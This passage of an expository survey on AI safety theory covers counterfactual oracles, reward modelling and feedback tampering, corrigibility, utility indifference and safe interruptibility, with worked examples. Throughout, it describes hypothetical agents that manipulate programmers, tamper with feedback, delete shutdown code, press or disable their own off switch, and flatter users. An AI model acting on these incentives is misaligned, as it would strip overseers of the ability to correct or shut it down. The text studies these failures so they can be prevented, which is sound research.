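R = −(F − o)² if E occurs, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It gets the highest expected reward by answering with the average value that F takes in those cases.

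Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the oracle predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people read. An oracle scored on the predictions people read would do best by predicting 10.5 for this company, which would be accurate only because the prediction itself raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

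An oracle can still give useful warnings if it predicts what would happen without its prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the answers and thereby make them false. It describes a variant in which answers are hidden from people only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as two worlds, with no arrow leading from the real one to the oracle's reward.

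The design limits what people can ask, because an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Users also can't put the question to a second oracle after the first answer disappears, because the first oracle might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The automatic scorer must also be secure.

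### Reward modelling

These designs require the agent to model the world well. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a more practical approach called reward modelling. A user gives feedback, a learned model turns it into a reward function, and the agent tries to maximise the reward. The feedback might consist of demonstrations, instructions or choices between two examples of the agent's behaviour. The user keeps giving feedback while the agent acts, so if the agent finds a loophole, the user can give that behaviour a low rating. For tasks too hard for a person to judge, Leike and colleagues suggested that the user get help from agents trained earlier in the same way.

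Developers who trained language models from human preferences in 2025 and 2026 used the same basic parts. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. But developers usually collect the comparisons in batches and score one answer or one task at a time, so the model has less to gain from influencing later feedback than an agent that learns from the same user for years. It can still learn to write answers that merely look good to the people comparing them. Many developers also use AI judges or automatic checkers, which have their own weaknesses.

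Everitt and colleagues show that basic reward modelling can still create an incentive to tamper with feedback. Judging the future by the present reward function removes this incentive only if the agent is also TI-unaware, meaning it ignores how later lessons will change its behaviour. They imagine an expert and a fool who both chase an agent around a grid to give it advice. A TI-aware agent runs from both until one catches it, and then runs only from the other. A TI-unaware agent doesn't run from either, so what it learns depends on whom it happens to meet. Everitt and colleagues therefore advise designers to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

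### Feedback the agent can reach

*REALab*, a simulated world that Kumar and colleagues built in 2020, lets researchers test whether a learning agent will tamper with its feedback when it can. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch, but in REALab all feedback passes through objects in the world, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart stores a number. If the agent moves one block, it corrupts the number until the next update, and if it moves the other, which serves as the reference point, it corrupts every later number as well. The agent can't alter the true score, so experimenters can compare that score with the feedback the agent received.

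The blocks represent anything that carries a person's judgement, including the person themselves. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that gets its user hooked on games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

Uesato and colleagues start from a safe but slow design in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting, so the action cannot corrupt its own score. Their decoupled approval method has a similar effect without the wait because the supervisor scores an action drawn independently of the one the agent performs.

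The proof assumes that tampering adds some amount c to the score, whichever action k the agent asks about. In the policy-gradient version, a higher score for k makes the agent more likely to choose k, and the average effect of tampering on this update is

E[ c × ∇log π(k) ] = E[c] × E[ ∇log π(k) ] = 0.

Here ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy that makes k more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. In the earlier example, where tampering added an average of 5 to every score, the extra points push the agent towards working as often as they push it towards the blocks, so the effects cancel. The expression splits into two factors only because the agent draws the two actions independently. Otherwise, high values of c would coincide with questions about tampering.

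The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for decoupling to work, which matters if a capable agent finds a method nobody has thought of. In their REALab experiments, Uesato and colleagues used an evaluator that took no account of tampering, and they report that the decoupled agents avoided it and still performed the task well. A version based on Q-learning updates its estimates more often for the actions it asks about more often, and it can end up tampering unless this is corrected.

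The assumption about c covers an assistant that makes its user more generous in all their ratings, but not one that gives its user a taste for addictive games, because that taste raises the scores of only some actions. Decoupled approval therefore protects better against a corrupted rating scale than against a change in what the user wants.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

An agent might avoid steering what people teach it by watching them without asking them anything, but their behaviour alone would not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is true even with perfect knowledge of how a person behaves. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting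 policy, π = p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same policy.

Suppose Anna says she wants to get fit but spends every evening on the sofa. Perhaps she wants to be fit and is bad at following her plans. But her behaviour also fits these explanations:

- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational and hates everything she does.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever her reward function is.

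Observing Anna more won't help, because all the explanations make the same predictions in every situation. What she says can't show which explanation is right either, because speech is also behaviour. If an agent guesses her reward function, its regret could be at least half the worst possible, as it could with arbitrarily corrupted rewards.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work here, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program in a reasonable programming language. The three odd explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be, because each needs only a description of Anna's behaviour and a few extra lines. The sensible explanation also has to specify her biases, down to details such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate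 more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is therefore longer than the odd ones, and they support this with evidence from psychology. Reversing the sign of both her planner and her reward function in the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann address the objection that people work out each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. They reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. The assumptions differ somewhat between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

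Another response comes from research on resource rationality, which treats biases as sensible uses of limited thinking time. If people's planners were nearly optimal in the environments where humans evolved, an observer could work backwards to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely hard in practice and assumes that people want roughly what evolution optimized for, which they don't. They are more hopeful about a method that starts by assuming a person is nearly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes. This method may well work for ordinary tasks, but it depends on the assumption of near-rationality.

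Agents can therefore still learn from people despite this result, but somebody has to supply the link between what people do and what they want. Uninfluenceable learning needs the same link, expressed as the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's goal. If the designers get these probabilities wrong, an agent with no incentive to manipulate anyone can still learn the wrong goal from honest teachers.

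## Can a utility function make an agent accept being shut down?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from honest teachers, so its designers need to be able to correct it or switch it off. But an agent that pursues its present goal has a reason to prevent this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether a different utility function could remove that reason. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, a corrigible agent:

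- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers; and
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or creates other agents.

An agent can meet some of these conditions and not others. The TI-unaware agent, for example, tolerates correction but does nothing to keep it possible.

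Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to take the obvious approach of subtracting utility for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the coil.

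### Act, button, act

To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues study only one kind of correction, a shutdown button, in a model with three steps:

1. The agent takes an action, a₁.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that shows which.
3. The agent takes a final action, a₂.

The programmers have two utility functions. U_N describes the normal work they want from the agent, but it is a first attempt and may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

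1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

A subagent is a program or machine that the agent creates to work for it, and a successor might be a rewritten version of the agent.

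Soares and colleagues take U_S as given, which they admit is unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its cranes at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. They use the button as a simple model of correction in general and don't expect anyone to install one on a real machine.

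### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest combination gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the payoff is 2 and the chance of a press is 50%. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

Suppose it can also mislead its programmers, which takes effort that lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. This is worth

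0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3,

so it misleads them.

A payoff of 20 causes the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. If the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90%, again lowering its payoff without a press from 10 to 9, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it raises the chance. An agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm until the programmers press it.

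With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduced the agent's utility by only 0.1, the payoff would have to be between 9.775 and 10.025. A payoff of exactly 10 works however small that reduction is, but only while normal work is worth 10. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might win the lottery. If its work were then worth 50, it would again have a reason to prevent a press. The programmers can't choose the right number in advance, because they don't know how well the agent will do.

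### A payoff that adjusts itself

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had already proposed a payoff based on the agent's own expectations. He imagined an AI whose makers don't fully understand its motives and have wired it to explosives that a person can detonate. Normally the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it could safely misbehave. But if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, taking control would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave the explosives alone.

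His method starts with an event that has two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, and compares possible worlds that have the same history up to that event. He leaves the utility of worlds with outcome 0 unchanged. He adjusts the utility of each world with outcome 1 by subtracting the average utility of the outcome-1 worlds and adding the average utility of the outcome-0 worlds. The two averages are then equal, so the agent doesn't care which outcome occurs. Designers can do this to a utility function they don't understand.

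Soares and colleagues apply a variation of this idea to the button:

- if nobody presses it, U = U_N;
- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁).

They choose the compensating term f(a₁) so that the agent expects the same utility in both cases, whatever its first action:

E[ U_N | no press, a₁ ] = E[ U_S | press, a₁ ] + f(a₁).

Rearranging this gives

f(a₁) = E[ U_N | no press, a₁ ] − E[ U_S | press, a₁ ].

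The first term adds back the utility of the work the agent loses by shutting down, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press of the shutdown button. It also gains nothing by causing a press, because the second term subtracts whatever it would gain from U_S.

This definition isn't circular, even though the compensation depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which includes the compensation. The compensation, f(a₁), adds the same amount to the utility of every final action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The agent's final action after a press therefore depends only on U_S, and f(a₁) can be calculated from it.

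Suppose U_S is 0 for a safe shutdown and −1,000 for anything else. If normal work is worth 10, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. If the button is pressed, shutting down is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and carrying on is worth −1,000 + 10 = −990, so the agent shuts down. If the agent puts effort into misleading its programmers, its work is worth only 9, and the compensation falls to 9. Misleading them is therefore worth 9 however it changes the chance of a press. That is less than the 10 the agent gets from working normally, so it doesn't mislead them.

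In general, the expected utility of a first action is

E[ U | a₁ ] = E[ U_N | no press, a₁ ].

Before it sees whether the button has been pressed, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues the normal utility function U_N and is certain nobody will press the button. It will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. A longer task requires a separate compensation for every partial history.

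Armstrong preferred to use an event with a constant probability, such as a quantum measurement. If the agent discovered that one outcome was impossible, his formula would require it to divide zero by zero. He also warned that a self-improving agent might keep the adjustment but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the value of misbehaving in situations where the event never happens.

### Successors that don't shut down

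Utility indifference fails the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. The agent could include a function that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the button. Suppose writing this function means giving up 0.1 units of normal work, and U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

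| | With the stop function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work (U_N) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility after a press (U_S) | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the function out, and a larger penalty would not change this, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. For the same reason, the agent would delete its own shutdown code if this made its normal work slightly easier. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S in the compensation. Because of that sign, the term compensates the agent for anything that makes a shutdown go badly.

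Soares and colleagues think this is hard to fix because the fourth and fifth conditions conflict. An agent that maximised only U_N before the button was pressed would leave the stop function out too. To include it, the agent must give up some normal work, and the conditions don't specify how much. The designers also can't demand that successors put obedience above everything else, because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

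The timing of the compensation also matters. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version that gives the agent what it would have expected to receive from the moment it reached the button. This doesn't discourage the agent from taking a route that avoids the button, or from turning itself into an agent without one, if it could do better that way. In Carey's example, the agent accepts shutdown only when avoiding the button carries a small penalty. Carey suggests instead giving the agent what it would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown.

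### Using the button to change the odds

The agent also has a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose it will observe a coin toss, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin must have landed heads, so

E[ U_N | no press, arm ] = 10.

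The agent therefore builds the arm. The coin is still fair, and the agent may know this. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and U adds enough compensation to bring the agent's total to 10. The agent's utility is 10 every time, but the programmers get heads no more often than before, and their agent shuts down half the time.

The earlier result doesn't rule this out because it covers only interference that lowers the expected value of normal work, given that nobody presses the button, and the arm raises that value. Similarly, an agent that could arrange a press after every losing draw would stake everything on a lottery ticket. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that the programmers would press the button.

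The agent also has an incentive to prevent presses that follow good luck. If a machine would press the button when a coin lands heads, the agent would dismantle the machine. Soares and colleagues find this more worrying when a person takes the machine's place. If the programmers are likely to step in whenever an outcome scores very high under U_N, the agent gains by changing the programmers. Since U_N may be wrong, these could be the occasions when they most need to step in.

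### From conditional to counterfactual buttons

One proposed repair gives the two utility functions fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press. Arbital gives the example

V(a) = 0.75 × E[ U_N | no press, a ] + 0.25 × E[ U_S | press, a ].

This agent cares about how a shutdown would go. On the construction site, including the stop function is worth 0.75 × 9.9 = 7.425, and leaving it out is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −242.5. But the agent still tries to make good outcomes seem more likely by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which has very low utility under U_N. If the agent commits to pressing the button only when the asteroid hits, it evaluates this plan as if the chance of impact had fallen to 25%.

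Replacing the fixed weight with the true chance of a press doesn't help, because the agent may have no stable plan. If it assumes a 10% chance of a press, pressing only after an impact seems to reduce the chance of impact to 10%. But under that plan, the true chance of a press is 99%. If the agent assumes 99% instead, it does better to press only if the asteroid misses. That makes the true chance of a press 1%, so the agent switches back to pressing only after an impact.

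Soares and colleagues suggested counterfactual reasoning as a possible solution. Conditional reasoning asks what an unpressed button would tell the agent about the coin. Counterfactual reasoning asks what would happen if something from outside held the button up and left everything else alone. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the resulting design causal indifference. The agent maximises

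E[ U_N | do(no press) ] + E[ U_S | do(press) ].

If something holds the button up, the coin can still land either way, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent gains nothing by building the arm. The formula also includes U_S without compensating for losses. The construction agent gets 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 if it writes the stop function and 10 − 1,000 = −990 if it doesn't, so it writes the function. The formula repairs both failures, but the designers still have to choose the size of the penalty, because the agent would leave the function out if doing so made its work more than 1,000 units more valuable.

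Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, shows how designers could produce this behaviour with an imaginary three-sided die. One side, which comes up very rarely, activates a hidden mechanism that keeps the button up even if someone pushes it. Another, equally rare, activates a mechanism that forces the button down. On the third side, the button works normally. The agent's utility is U_N if the first mechanism is activated, U_S if the second is activated, and 0 if the button works normally.

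Only the two rare cases affect the agent's utility, and in those cases guarding or pushing the button has no effect. The agent can see the button but not the die, so it also shuts down after a normal press, in case the die was responsible. Before it sees the button, it will probably gather resources and put off important decisions, since it doesn't yet know which utility function it will need.

Taylor found two problems with this design:

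- **Bad bets.** Suppose the agent sees a programmer reach for the button. In the cases that affect its utility, the die alone decides what the button does, so the programmer's movement tells it nothing. It may accept a bet at even odds that the button will stay up, and it will almost certainly lose.
- **Preventing resistance.** If people push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent in another way, such as with bombs. This would reduce U_N in exactly the case where the die holds the button up. The agent therefore has a reason to make sure beforehand that people won't resist after the button fails, for example by manipulating them.

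Telling people not to use bombs would remove the second problem only if they complied, and would leave them with no alternative if the button really did break. According to Taylor, both problems arise because the agent disregards nearly everything that is likely to happen. She was unsure whether any form of utility indifference could avoid them.

### Five ways to make an agent indifferent

The button is one case of a more general problem, in which an agent's reward depends on an event the agent can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three aims that designers might have: to make the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event, to make the agent act as if an event could never happen, or to make the agent switch from one goal to another without preparing for the switch. The paper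 sets out five methods for achieving these aims and illustrates them with a robot at a concert.

At the door, the robot gives wristbands to visitors who seem old enough to drink. Later, it serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three. The robot loses 1 for checking a visitor's ID. If it doesn't check, a person does so one time in a hundred, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot by 1 for it. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving a visitor with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a visitor without one.

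The robot can expect a reward of about 0.50 per visitor if it judges visitors honestly by their appearance, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, because it will sell more drinks. Each method changes the reward to remove this incentive.

| Method | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compound reward | The drinks reward depends on an event whose probability the robot can't affect | A wristband isn't such an event |
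| Policy counterfactual | The drinks reward depends on whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID | The real event no longer gives people control |
| Causal counterfactual | Serving drinks counts only if a person checked the visitor's ID, and the robot gains 1 for an adult and loses 1 for a minor | The designers must find a suitable event that the robot can't affect |
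| Effective disbelief | Both jobs count only if a person checks the visitor's ID, so the robot acts as if this always happens | It works only for events the robot can't affect |
| Seamless transition | The robot maximises its door reward first and its drinks reward later, with a correction at the switch | The robot loses nothing by deleting the correction |

Effective disbelief works because a reward that never changes can't influence a decision. If a coin landing heads gets you the same amount whatever you do, you may as well bet everything on tails. The robot likewise ignores the cases in which nobody checks. In the remaining cases, a person takes back any wristband the robot gave to a minor, so handing out extra wristbands brings no extra drinks.

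The seamless transition is closest to the shutdown design. It gives the agent a correction equal to what it could still have expected from its old goal, minus what it expects from its new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then acts optimally for the old goal before the switch and for the new one after it. However, the agent would expect the same total if it deleted the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the correction.

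All these methods, like Armstrong's original one, work on reward functions that the designers don't fully understand. But Armstrong and O'Rourke regard corrigibility as a further aim, because a corrigible agent actively helps people correct it.

### What indifference leaves unprotected

Carey and Everitt ask what an agent must do for a person to be in control of it. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one. They define three properties that together prevent this:

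- **Obedience:** the agent, along with any subagents, always shuts down when the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be worse off if the agent continues.
- **Caution:** shutting down would not leave the person with negative expected utility, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Without precautions, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would not switch it off.

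An agent with all three properties is called *shutdown instructable*, and its expected value to the person is provably at least 0. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as it would by always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

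An agent could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*. For example, a chatbot might manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down whenever the user would want it to, but only because it has worked out their wishes correctly. If the user came to care only about having their instructions followed, the same chatbot would give them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient agent with a vigilant user doesn't have this weakness, provided the user stays vigilant after changing their mind.

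Under these definitions, Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference works if the user remains vigilant, the agent can still shut down after whatever first action it prefers, both instructions are always possible, and shutting down is never harmful. The second condition fails if the agent builds machines that it can't stop. Causal indifference requires only that some policy would keep shutdown possible, because the agent then has a reason to choose that policy. But it still needs a vigilant user, and its formula doesn't ensure one.

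In the counterexample, a person wants the agent to shut down half the time. Left alone, they ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one. If the agent manipulates them, they sometimes fail to ask. Manipulation also earns the agent a small reward unrelated to the shutdown button. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever they say. The person's expected utility is −1/4, lower than if the agent had shut down.

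Indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the request, but the agent can still influence it as a side effect of other behavior. For example, a chatbot might flatter users to keep them talking, and the flattery might also stop them from noticing that they would be better off leaving. Neither design gives the chatbot a reason to avoid this or to tell users what it is doing.

Even full shutdown instructability permits some manipulation, whereas Soares and colleagues' definition rules out any attempt to manipulate the programmers. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the benefit outweighed the harm, a vigilant person would have no reason to ask for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt define control by what the agent does, so people can test for it without knowing the agent's intentions.

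Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the algorithm will find a shutdown instructable one. However, vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Designers would therefore have to approximate the constraints. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits to help the person stay vigilant, and a preference for small or reversible effects could make shutdown less harmful. But the guarantee requires the person to be vigilant with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

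## How do learning agents respond to being interrupted?

Utility indifference adjusts an agent's utility function so that the agent has no motive to influence a shutdown. But an agent that learns by trial and error also learns from its interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors before it can earn anything. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

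The rewards were sensible, and the person interrupted the robot only to keep it dry, but the robot learned the wrong behavior because its data made the interruptions look like part of the task. A robot that could reach its shutdown button might learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix the problem by deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to bias what the robot learns.

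### Overriding the agent's actions

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it is no longer an event in the environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h), a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the history h calls for an interruption, for example because somebody has pressed the button;
- π_INT, the policy that the agent follows during an interruption, such as going indoors; and
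- θₜ, the probability that an interruption called for at step t takes effect.

The agent follows the interruption policy π_INT with probability θₜ × I(h), and its own policy π otherwise. For example, a robot interrupted when it rains goes inside, and its learning algorithm records this action as if the robot had chosen it.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. More precisely, for every I and every π_INT, there must be a sequence θₜ that rises towards 1 and for which

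V(π*, h) − V(π, h) → 0.

Here h is the agent's history, including interruptions, and π* is the best policy for the original task. Both values assume no further interruptions. In the strong version of the definition, the difference tends to zero, while in the weak version only its average over time does. A safely interruptible robot will keep going out for boxes however often people bring it back in.

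The probability θₜ that the robot obeys an interruption has to approach 1 because people need the button to work. But if it were 1 from the start, and a person stopped the robot every time it went outside, the robot would never learn what fetching a box is worth. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, on its nth visit to a state, the robot tries a random action with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n, so it does both with probability 1/n. The expected number of uninterrupted experiments in that state is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the robot never stops experimenting. If it ignored interruptions with probability 1/n instead, the expected number would be only about 2.6, so it would make two or three uninterrupted experiments in that state and then probably no more.

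On this schedule, the button has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that schedules this slow account for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster one may be enough in practice. The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, so none of its experiments can do permanent damage. This is a strong assumption for a robot that needs an emergency button.

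### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two common model-free methods respond to interruptions in opposite ways. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step, they mix the old estimate with a new one made from the reward r and the estimated value of the next state s′.

| Method | Updated value of Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ] |
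| Sarsa | (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) ] |

The learning rate α determines how much weight the new estimate gets. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action a′ available in the next state, while in Sarsa a′ is the action the agent performs there.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends fetching boxes outside, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. Before anyone interrupts it, the robot has learned that going outside is worth 9 and sorting is worth 8.7. Once it is outside, fetching is worth 10 and going back in is worth 8.1. The robot now goes out, which earns nothing in itself. It starts to rain, and the override sends the robot back inside. The two methods update the value of going outside as follows:

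- Q-learning: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.
- Sarsa: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 8.1) = 8.145.

Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken outside, so the interruption doesn't change its estimate for going out. Sarsa uses the action the robot was forced to take, so its estimate for going out falls below the 8.7 for sorting and the robot stays inside. A few dry trips would restore the estimate. But if people interrupt the robot at half of all its steps outside, Sarsa's estimates settle at 6 for sorting and about 5.2 for going out, and the robot stays inside permanently.

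Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including the effects of interruptions. Its estimates are accurate for a robot that people will keep interrupting, but the robot can learn from them to avoid being interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, draws a′ from the robot's own policy, even if the override makes the robot do something else. Under that policy, the robot in the example would almost always fetch a box, so the estimate stays at 9. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, while ordinary Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

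### Larger worlds and several agents

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for environments in which the agent can't see the full state and mistakes may be permanent. AIXI may explore too little for this, so they used an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. This agent has a list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, but occasionally explores at random for a while. With its original exploration schedule, it would still have to ignore about 38% of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, which cuts the figure to 7%. They prove that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in every computable environment without randomness.

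In these environments, the definition compares the agent with the best it could do from its present situation, so an agent that has burned down the warehouse can still pass if it acts as well as possible from then on.

When several agents learn together, one can learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's car still obeys him, but he can no longer safely use the brake, even if there is snow on the road.

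The original definition doesn't carry over to this case, because no policy is best for one car regardless of what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given joint action. Q-learning meets this condition if each agent sees what all the others do. Agents that see only their own actions mistake the others' forced behaviour for normal behaviour, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that they can also meet the condition if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected observations from their data.

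### What the definition doesn't cover

Safe interruptibility describes what an agent has learned after unlimited time, so an agent could avoid interruptions for its first million steps and still satisfy the definition. The definition also doesn't cover the agent's incentives while it is learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined these incentives with causal influence diagrams. They model the supervisor as a rule that determines the agent's actual action from its policy and current state. An agent might resist such a supervisor by seeking situations where it interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. It might also adopt a policy that the supervisor will allow, such as one that looks harmless on inspection but isn't.

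| Learning method | Incentive to disable the off switch? | Incentive to get its present action past the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Safe-Sarsa | No | No |
| Q-learning | No | No |

Evolution strategies try many policies and favour those that collect the most total reward, so they favour any behaviour that prevents a reward-reducing interruption. According to Kaddour and colleagues' summary, Sarsa ignores the supervisor's effect on the present action but accounts for the effect on later ones. Safe-Sarsa behaves like Q-learning even though it is on-policy, so Langlois and Everitt reject the view that off-policy learning makes an agent ignore interruptions. The agent's response depends instead on whether the update uses the agent's chosen action or the supervisor's.

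An agent that ignores interference also ignores some things it should notice. Langlois and Everitt point out that a Q-learning agent will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors if the damage only changes which actions it can carry out. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. It should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but a safely interruptible robot plans as if it will not be switched off.

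In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) objects that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption. An advanced agent might foresee its first interruption and realise that it has to keep running to achieve its goal. It would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent avoids this only because it plans as if it will always choose its own actions. An embedded agent that studied its own hardware could find the override and include it in its plans.

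### Early tests in grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test environments from DeepMind, one of which has an off switch. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped and held until the episode ends at step 100. It can prevent this by taking a slightly longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

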